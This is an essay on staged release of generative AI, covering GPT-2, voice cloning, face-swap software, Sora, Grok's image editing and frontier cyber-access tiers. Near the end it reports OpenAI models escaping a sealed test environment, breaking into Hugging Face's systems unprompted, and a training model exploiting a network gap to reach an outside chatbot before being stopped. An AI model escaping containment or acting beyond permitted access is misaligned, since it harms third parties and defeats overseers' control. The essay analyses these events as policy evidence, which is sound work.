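A partner at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and did so for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's texts. The company thought this too low to rely on, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are synthetic, and that the detector also wrongly flags 5 percent of human posts. It would flag

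$$0.95 \times 10{,}000 + 0.05 \times 990{,}000 = 59{,}000$$

posts, of which 49,500 would be by humans. A platform that deleted every flagged post would mostly be deleting its users' own writing.

Forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, but Solaiman and colleagues saw few concrete plans, and the talk had declined by mid-May. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, which would mean that OpenAI's warning had itself drawn attention to possible misuse. By November they had still found no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have helped, but it was also hard to get consistently convincing text from GPT-2 without human supervision, so criminals may not have found it worth the trouble. The team acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

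### The students who copied it

OpenAI could not keep the full GPT-2 model scarce for nine months. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Most kept their versions private, and other laboratories also adopted staged releases. This is encouraging evidence that one developer's caution can influence others.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling, opposed withholding GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argue that withholding the model gave little protection because so many people could copy it, and that defenders needed large models to recognize generated text. They valued the computing at about $50,000 and said that Google, which provided it through a program for researchers, was not endorsing their views. They tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators with technical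 questions, without success.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a copy in about a week and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His copy was also significantly worse than the original, though its design was nearly identical. The Brown model came closer, with similar scores on most tests. A published description therefore gives competitors a good start, but they may still need time to match the original.

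Evidence was only part of the reason for the final step. Other organizations had released larger models since August, and OpenAI also wanted to complete its test case. It had chosen its own partners and judged the results itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering report.

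More outsiders would make for a better test, but they also make a leak more likely. If each of $n$ partners has a 1 percent chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is about 4 percent for four partners and 95 percent for 300. These odds are invented, but the risk is real. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers before publishing the trained model. Someone leaked the model 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The company had intended to publish it anyway, so the leak shortened the test but did not change the outcome.

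### Four voice systems kept from the public

In November 2016, Adobe demonstrated VoCo, an experimental program that let users edit recorded speech by typing. With about 20 minutes of a person's speech, it could add words the person had never said. The presenter altered a recording of the comedian Keegan-Michael Key in front of Jordan Peele, who later made the Obama deepfake. Adobe never sold VoCo, but fear of misuse was not necessarily the reason, because the company had shown it at an event for experiments that might not become products.

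Microsoft and Meta were more explicit about the risk. Microsoft did not release VALL-E, which could copy a voice from three seconds of speech, because people could use it for impersonation, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). It later described the successor, VALL-E 2, as "purely a research project". Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 but withheld the model and code, citing potential misuse. The Independent noted that Meta did not name specific harms. The Stack pointed out that Meta's chief executive was promoting open-source AI at the time and that the company had released its Llama language models to researchers that February. Meta therefore treated text and voice models differently, even though both had the same owner and the same income behind them.

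OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company gradually introduced its own system, Voice Engine, which it built in late 2022. The company tested the system internally and showed it to policymakers in the summer of 2023. In September it used Voice Engine to let ChatGPT speak, but only in the voices of actors it had hired. Developers got six preset voices in November, and a few partners tested the cloning feature.

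In March 2024 OpenAI announced its voice-cloning feature but didn't open it to the public. Edwards (2024) reported in *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won’t Release the Tech Yet* that the company had planned a developer trial that month but scaled it back. The trial would have included about 100 developers, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*, which cites a draft announcement seen by TechCrunch.

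OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) reports that the partners needed explicit consent from each speaker, had to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic, and could not let individual users create their own voices. One partner, a hospital group in Rhode Island, restored a young patient's voice from a video she had recorded for a school project. Her doctors could confirm, without a spoken consent check, that she wanted the voice.

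How long the public had to wait for something comparable depends on what counts as comparable. The table uses the first widely available tool that could copy another person from a recording.

| System | Shown to the public | Speech needed | Comparable tool | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe VoCo | November 2016 | About 20 minutes | A student's free program, June 2019 | 31 months |
| Microsoft VALL-E | January 2023 | 3 seconds | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | Less than a month |
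| Meta Voicebox | June 2023 | 2 seconds | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None |
| OpenAI Voice Engine | March 2024 | 15 seconds | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None |

Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège, built his voice-cloning program from a paper Jia and colleagues at Google had published a year earlier. His clones sounded rougher than VoCo's demonstration. By September 2017, ten months after that demonstration, people who only wanted to copy their own voice could use Lyrebird's website.

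For Voicebox, "none" may be too harsh. Gizmodo wrote that ElevenLabs normally needed a fair amount more speech for a good result. F5-TTS, a free model based on similar principles, appeared in October 2024, sixteen months after Meta announced Voicebox.

The wait had almost disappeared by 2023 because companies were now selling the product that laboratories were withholding. OpenAI kept its own software from fraudsters by being cautious, but the maker of the fake Biden recording used ElevenLabs instead. In its announcement, OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, which was useful advice whatever happened to Voice Engine. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reports that OpenAI widened access in December 2025, but only for eligible customers who went through its sales staff.

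### A face-swap project that refused to help pornographers

Volunteers had fewer ways to control their software. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues studied a project that had grown out of the original Reddit code. They interviewed eleven participants, all men, including developers, moderators and users, mostly for about an hour each.

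The project's leaders publicly opposed sexual deepfakes and banned people who asked for help making them. One leader explained that moderators could not tell whether a request concerned a consenting wife or a neighbor's child, so they refused all pornography. The rule applied to the forums but not to the program, which anyone could download. One leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using it for pornography. He tried not to read those details, because he needed the reports to fix bugs.

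Participants blamed the license for their lack of control. The project used the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose and requires published modifications to carry the same terms. Changing the license later would have required the agreement of every contributor, some of them anonymous. Widder and colleagues found that members treated the freedom to use software for anything as a given, although the project's leaders had rewritten the program and chosen the license themselves.

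The leaders considered a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify fakes. They rejected both because a programmer could remove them and publish an altered copy, known as a fork. They feared users would move to the fork, which would have no moderators. The quick spread of DeepNude copies makes this fear credible. But one participant thought a filter would stop "a lot of people", because many who wanted pornography had little interest in how the software worked.

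He may well have been right, since most people on a face-swapping forum cannot rewrite the program. But if a well-known fork existed, they would only need to download it. A filter's value would then depend on how well the main project stayed ahead of its forks in quality and support, which nobody has measured.

Refusing support had a similar limit, because people this project turned away could get help at MrDeepFakes. But the ban kept volunteers from spending time on sexual deepfakes and showed newcomers what the group considered acceptable.

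The project's leaders acted partly out of conviction and partly under pressure from platforms. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put its page behind a login, and Discord had banned some members. The leaders deleted pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had made a condition of removing the login requirement. They resented that a rival project could link to a pornography site without, as far as they knew, facing the same treatment.

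The study relies on what participants said about themselves, and it covers a project chosen for its unusual willingness to discuss ethics. It is a good guide to how conscientious developers justified their choices, but not to how typical those developers were.

### Was it going to happen anyway?

Several of Widder's participants thought that nothing they did would matter, because other programs existed and "this genie's out of the bottle". That argument was reasonable for the 2017 code, which was on thousands of computers, but weaker for their own later work on a project that made face swapping easier and more realistic. One of its leaders was proud of bringing an obscure technology to ordinary people. If each contributor assumes that someone else would do the work, they can together help cause the result they consider inevitable.

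Some participants also took comfort in how hard it was to make a convincing fake. The same project was working to remove that difficulty.

Even if a technology is bound to arrive, its date is not fixed. Let $h$ be the harm that its absence prevents each month, $d$ the number of months a developer waits, and $r$ the number of months before someone else releases something comparable. The harm that waiting prevents is roughly

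$$V = h \times \min(d, r)$$

Inevitability means only that $r$ is finite. Waiting is useless when $r$ is zero, as it nearly was for VALL-E. $r$ was about four years for Face2Face and about six months for GPT-2, although OpenAI waited nine months. The formula assumes that one more copy of an available tool does no extra harm, so it slightly undervalues the restraint of developers who stay out of a crowded market. It also leaves out the benefits that people lose while they wait, such as a patient's restored voice.

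Cost strongly affects $r$. Copying GPT-2 took $50,000 worth of computing in 2019, about 90 times what the journalist Timothy Lee spent on his face swap that year, so far fewer people could defect. But prices fall, and Willison (2024) noted that a programmer could by then train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for $20.

A delay helps more if somebody uses it to prepare. In MIT Technology Review, Aviv Ovadya conceded that it was "not entirely false" to say the technology would get made anyway, but argued that "the how and when matter significantly". He expected many safeguards to provide only a little time, which platforms and governments would have to use well. They mostly did not use it well against sexual deepfakes. The removal duties in the Take It Down Act began more than eight years after the Reddit forum opened.

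### DeepFaceLab's case for openness

Petrov and colleagues defended publishing DeepFaceLab as a public service. They argued that detecting a fake after it has spread is always too late, so people should learn in advance how good a fake can be. Lyrebird had made much the same argument about voices. Petrov and colleagues also wanted to give detection researchers realistic examples to work with, and the million-dollar Deepfake Detection Challenge organized by Facebook and Microsoft included videos made with their methods. They cited entertainment as another purpose and hoped film studios would save money by putting stars' faces on stunt performers.

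Researchers working on detection need fake videos more than they need the public to have the program, which weakens the argument that releasing it helps detection. OpenAI recognized this in May 2019, when it published texts from the full GPT-2 while still withholding the model. Even with good examples, the winning entry in the Facebook contest correctly classified only about 65 percent of the videos in the final hidden test, when guessing would have got about half right. Detection also does little for the women in sexual deepfakes, who suffer even when viewers know the videos are fake.

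### The Partnership on AI's framework

OpenAI's work on GPT-2 led to talks with the Partnership on AI about when researchers should publish risky work. Large technology companies had founded the Partnership, a nonprofit, in 2016. In February 2023 the Partnership issued *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a voluntary framework for companies that build the tools, people who make content with them and platforms that distribute the results. It asks them to obtain consent, disclose that media is synthetic and try to prevent specific harms, including sexual deepfakes.

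The framework's first ten supporters were Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating company Bumble, TikTok, OpenAI, the human rights group WITNESS, and three sellers of synthetic media: Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Synthesia already checked consent, and Respeecher sold cloned voices to film studios, so following the framework meant doing little beyond what their customers already required. None of the six voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports later examined was among the ten.

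Evidence of compliance comes mainly from the supporters, who agreed to write case studies about how they applied the framework. The Partnership published the first of these in March 2024. A case study can show a useful procedure, but a company choosing its own example is unlikely to pick its worst failure. An outside test, such as trying to clone a voice or post an unlabeled fake, would be much more informative, but the framework does not require one.

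### Who paid for caution

The money behind each of these efforts helps explain who could afford to wait.

| Effort | Who paid | What caution cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding Face2Face's code | Universities and a research institute | Perhaps some influence, since other researchers could not easily build on it |
| Staging GPT-2 | OpenAI's donors and investors | Staff time and legal negotiations, but no sales |
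| Withholding VALL-E and Voicebox | Microsoft and Meta, from other businesses | Possible sales, small beside their income |
| Restricting Voice Engine | OpenAI's investors and paying customers | A share of a fast-growing market |
| Banning sexual content from a face-swap forum | Volunteers and donors | Moderators' time and some users |
| The Partnership on AI's framework | Technology companies and foundations | Little for firms that already checked consent |

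ElevenLabs's revenue gives an idea of how much income the large companies gave up. Its annual recurring revenue is $700 million, only part of which comes from cloning, and even the full amount is less than half a percent of the roughly $160 billion that Meta took in during 2024. In the inequality $bH > fR$, the lost share of income $f$ was therefore close to zero for Meta, while a scandal could have damaged a brand with billions of users. OpenAI probably gave up more, but it could still sell Voice Engine's preset voices.

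GPT-2 was even easier to delay, because OpenAI was not selling it. In July 2019, halfway through the staged release, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company, so OpenAI did not need quick income from the model.

The volunteers' project accepted donations but had no corporate owner, and its moderators feared that abandoning the open-source license would end the free help it depended on. They chose instead to ban forum posts, which put none of this at risk and helped them keep their page on GitHub.

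Solaiman found that among AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022, large companies increasingly kept theirs closed, while the most open releases came from groups founded to promote openness, such as the volunteer collective EleutherAI. Large companies have the money to be cautious, but keeping a model closed also protects their investment from competitors, so it is poor evidence that they are concerned about misuse.

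Ovadya wanted funders to change these incentives by refusing to support any company that did not try to prevent misuse. This would have had little effect on DeepFaceLab or the first face-swap code, whose makers needed no investors, but it could have mattered for voice cloning, where investors funded the products that made the laboratories' caution irrelevant.

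## Are frontier AI models reaching the market in the same way?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Their developers often widen access in steps, but this is a staged release only if they check for harm before each step. A company may instead invite users in batches because it is short of computing power, or serve its best-paying customers first because it needs income. A developer is staging by price if customers can get access sooner just by paying more, and by risk if they must first prove who they are and what they plan to do, or wait for the result of a safety test.

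Developers now release the hacking abilities of their general-purpose models in stages based on risk, with stricter limits than almost anyone placed on face swapping. The way companies release products that copy real people has changed much less.

### Sora's permission system

OpenAI launched its Sora app on September 30, 2025. The app turned a written description into a ten-second video with sound, and users could appear in the videos. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), they first had to prove their identity by following a series of instructions. They could then let friends use their likeness, and could delete any video that included it. The app rejected photographs with people in them. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) adds that users could withdraw permission at any time and that the company took measures to block depictions of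 public figures.

This was a much stronger consent check than the face apps Reface and Wombo had offered. OpenAI also gave up little by requiring it, because much of the fun was in making videos with willing friends.

OpenAI widened access based on capacity and price. Heavy users of the older Sora and subscribers to the expensive Pro plan came first, then people on cheaper plans, then everyone else. Each new user got invitation codes to share. OpenAI had people try to misuse the system before launch, but paying for Pro does not make someone less likely to misuse another person's likeness.

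Problems appeared while the app was still invitation-only. People who shared their likeness had almost no say at first in how others used it, 9to5Mac reported, and OpenAI later added controls. Some users generated the likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. In a joint statement with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI expressed regret and said its policy had required permission from the start. The company also stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter complained, according to Fortune (2025).

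The consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw the app, arguing that the company had rushed it out to beat competitors. J.B. Branch, who wrote the demand, said the new protections were "all well and good if you're famous" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*, 2025). This criticism is a little unfair, since the ban on photographs of people protected everyone.

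The ban lasted less than six months. On March 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that users could upload pictures of other people if they attested that those people had consented. OpenAI placed tighter limits on videos made this way, but the proof of consent was now the uploader's promise, much like the box that ElevenLabs' customers ticked for quick clones.

### Why Sora closed

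The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It had launched the app to win attention and potentially advertising money, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), and *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review article, notes that chief executive Sam Altman also planned to make money from users' likenesses. The audience did not last. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora cost about a million dollars a day while its users fell from about a million to 500,000. At the lower number, that comes to

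$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000} = \$2 \text{ per user per day}$$

or about $60 a month, three times the price of OpenAI's $20 subscription.

OpenAI decided to discontinue its Sora video app partly because it wanted the computing power for business products. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that a planned $1 billion investment from Disney ended with the app, before any money changed hands. Copyright disputes and worries about the brand also played a part, but the computing cost alone would have been hard to justify. A nudify site that charges 31 cents for a still image does not have comparable costs.

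The app went offline on April 26. According to a summary of Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026), videos that people had already downloaded and shared remained available, and critics complained that anyone harmed by them still had no redress. The closure may not be final. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported later in the year that the company was considering bringing the app back.

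### Grok's picture editing

On December 29, 2025, users of the social network X got a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could ask Grok's account to undress a woman in a photograph or put her in a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

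Three organizations estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Times ran two AI models on part of the output, one to find women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the British nonprofit that had tested voice-cloning tools in 2024, drew a random sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used its own sample.

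| Count | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | About 65% were sexualized, or 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

CCDH also estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 sexualized images of children. The New York Times gives the basis for that number, which is 101 such images in the sample. If 3 million images were 65 percent of the total, the total was about 4.6 million, so each sampled image represents about 230:

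$$101 \times 230 \approx 23{,}000$$

Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about people's ages would widen that range. A count of finished pictures also can't show how many of the people in them were real or had objected.

Even at the lowest estimate of 200,000 pictures a day, Grok's account took only about five hours to match the 43,000 videos that MrDeepFakes had collected in more than five years. A still picture of someone in a bikini usually does less harm than an explicit video, but Grok's pictures affected many more women and appeared where their friends and colleagues could see them.

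X first responded by limiting the feature to paying users on January 9, according to Newswav. ElevenLabs had also started with a paywall. On X, subscribers could still undress strangers in images for five days, until the company added technical restrictions on January 14. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the separate Grok app could reportedly still undress people after that, and that 29 percent of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on January 15.

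Governments reacted faster than they usually had to synthetic media. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. The European ban on nudification tools followed that December.

xAI was neither anonymous nor poor, so neither explains why it released the feature to everyone at once. Its size did give regulators somebody to pursue, and the main restrictions arrived 16 days after the feature. MrDeepFakes stayed up for seven years.

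### Anthropic's rules for hacking

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been much stricter about computer security. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help people fix it or exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most security work for this reason. From about April 2026, a group of organizations that protect critical software could use a more capable model, Claude Mythos.

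On June 12, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, citing national security. Two weeks later it let more than 100 "trusted" American organizations use Mythos again, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Contrary to the access ratchet, access narrowed in this case because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled.

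In October Anthropic created three levels of access, which a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), describes in detail:

- Defense Access covers work such as monitoring networks and analyzing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply.
- Red Team Access covers simulated attacks on a client's systems, and only organizations can have it.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and the strictest requirements.

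Customers at every level must let Anthropic retain their data, which makes misuse easier to investigate.

The November release is an unusually clear case of staging by risk. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks Fable's safeguards on hacking and biology. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model returns. A company that wants Mythos for ordinary office work cannot buy it at that price, and apparently cannot get it by offering more.

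Anthropic can afford this partly because it can separate the dangerous use from most of the profitable ones. It keeps selling Fable to programmers and office workers while it vets the security firms, so the share of income lost to the safeguard, $f$ in the earlier inequality $bH > fR$, is probably small. Nudify sites, by contrast, had nothing else to sell. Anthropic's blocks do sometimes stop honest customers from doing harmless programming, which the company says it is working to fix.

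### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

1. During research, the model works in a sealed environment without internet access, and OpenAI monitors everything it produces.
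2. Staff then use it for real work. It can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behavior.
3. Before release, the company runs more tests and brings in outside testers for the most capable models. Afterwards it also searches for users who try to misuse them.

OpenAI tightened these rules after its models escaped a sealed environment during an internal security test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the library of AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In August the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's next model "Critical" for hacking ability, the top rating, which no earlier model had received. It also set stronger safeguards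 as a condition.

Another escape occurred on September 20, when a model in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Evidence of danger delayed the next step, as it should in a staged release, but for less than two weeks.

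The staff-use stage has also proved useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways existing tests had missed. Staff discovered the failures during limited use, and the company suspended access while it wrote new tests. Those exposed to the failures were mainly OpenAI employees, who had at least some idea of what they were using.

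The weak point is that OpenAI judges the evidence about its own models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders may reject its advice. A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees those leaders. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring. The committee provides some check, but OpenAI still runs the tests, as it did with GPT-2, and now has far more revenue at stake.

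Other developers have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. Companies wrote these policies themselves, but some of their promises now overlap with legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier models and the European Union's code of practice.

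### Selected users and paying subscribers

Some limited releases are harder to classify. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in its ranking on October 28, 2026, when only selected users could try it. Outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone whether Google was still testing for harm, lacked computing power, or wanted the attention that exclusivity attracts.

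OpenAI's Dots are personal agents, programs that can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers on its more expensive plans and opened them to those paying $20 a month on December 2, as Fortune reported that month. Starting with the subscribers who pay more has an ordinary explanation, since an agent that works all day uses a lot of computing.

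Releasing a product to a small group of paying users can still reveal faults before a wider release. But a high subscription price doesn't protect people who receive unwanted emails from a subscriber's agent. The models inside such a product may have already passed a safety review, so a company can release a model in stages based on risk, then release the product in stages based on price.

| Release | Who got it first | What led to wider access |
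|---|---|---|
| Sora app | Heavy users and Pro subscribers | Invitations and room for more users |
| Grok's photo editing | X users in general | No steps, only restrictions afterwards |
| Claude Mythos | Organizations protecting critical software | Identity and security checks, and government approval |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected users | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Astra | Researchers, then staff | Safety reviews |
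| Dots | Subscribers on expensive plans | A cheaper plan about three months later |

### How long can staging last?

The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months. Once a downloadable model matches Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic's checks will mostly inconvenience its own customers. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can also try to remove its safeguards.

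OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Some invented numbers show what it could be worth. Suppose that vetted organizations fix a tenth of the remaining serious flaws in their software each month. After $m$ months they have fixed

$$1 - 0.9^m$$

of them, which is 47 percent after six months and 72 percent after twelve. Half a year of restricted access would therefore do a great deal of good and still leave more than half of the flaws for attackers to find.

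The window for a particular ability may be longer or shorter than the general gap between models. Open-weight models might be further behind in hacking than in writing, or a developer might withhold a model that was good at hacking. The largest models also need expensive hardware to run, which would keep a teenager from using them but not an organized criminal group.

Even a few months is longer than the window for Voice Engine, which had closed before OpenAI announced it.

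### Where the comparison holds

Competition affects frontier AI models much as it did face apps and voice clones. Sora's critics said OpenAI had rushed to launch before its rivals, and pressure from Anthropic later helped persuade OpenAI to spend its computing power elsewhere. Google and xAI continued with video after OpenAI left, so a company that gives up a product cannot count on others doing the same.

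The harm also falls on outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's security test, and the women whose photographs Grok altered had not agreed to be undressed. But Hugging Face is a company with engineers and lawyers, and OpenAI investigated the break-in and published a report. A woman in an altered picture often doesn't know who asked for it. Developers therefore seem likely to bear a larger share of the harm, $b$, when a model damages another business than when it humiliates a private person. This may be one reason why developers vet users before giving them access to hacking capabilities but only ask them to tick a box before using someone's likeness.

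Some steps remain irreversible. OpenAI could close Sora and Anthropic could suspend Mythos, but neither could undo what people had already made or done with them. A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to suspend it.

### Where it fails

Cost is the most obvious difference. The journalist Timothy Lee spent $552 on his face swap, while running Sora cost that much every 48 seconds. Very few organizations can build a frontier model, whereas the face-swapping code of 2017 could reach thousands of computers before anyone considered regulating it. Agreements and laws are far more practical when they cover only a handful of developers.

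High costs also create pressure that the hobbyists never felt, because large investors expect products. A volunteer could drop a face-swapping project and lose only spare time. OpenAI's latest funding round had passed $120 billion by March 2026, according to Field. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) linked the end of Sora to a possible sale of shares to the public.

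The other difference is that the developers of frontier models are publicly known. The American government could order Anthropic to suspend a model because it knew which company to contact, but nobody could have sent such an order to the anonymous Reddit user "deepfakes". Grok is the main reason not to rely too heavily on this difference, because xAI was also publicly known and still made it easier to alter strangers' photographs than any anonymous seller had.

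### Early release or caution?

The best argument for releasing early is that developers learn from use what they otherwise would not. After users filled Sora with copyrighted cartoon characters, OpenAI changed its policy and promised rights holders more control. *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* quotes Altman as saying that people reacted differently once they saw the videos. The failures that OpenAI's staff found in July also support the argument, because the company's formal tests had missed them.

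Restricting access also harms some of those left out. A list of a hundred approved American organizations excludes a small foreign hospital, or the volunteer who maintains a free program that thousands of companies depend on. Both may face attackers who have found another tool. Vetting also gives a great deal of power to the companies and officials who draw up the list.

However, the people harmed by an early release are often not the ones who enjoy the product, and they cannot undo the leak of a picture or the theft of a database. Branch argued that much of the harm from Sora was foreseeable and that OpenAI could have made different design choices before the launch.

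Much depends on how rare the misuse is. If one user in 10,000 would attempt something, the chance that a trial with $n$ ordinary users includes at least one such person is

$$1 - 0.9999^n$$

or about 10 percent for a thousand users and almost certainty for 100,000. For rare misuse, then, a small trial of ordinary customers can easily miss the problem. A wide release will find it, but so may a few testers whose job is to attempt the worst things they can think of, and they can do it without harming anybody.

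Grok's misuse was not rare. If 65 percent of pictures were sexualized, as CCDH estimated, ten pictures chosen at random would have included at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.35^{10} \approx 99.997\%$$

xAI could have learned what people would do with the feature by testing it with a few hundred users, even though they might have behaved better in a private trial than a crowd egging each other on in public. Instead, it released the feature to everyone on X at once.
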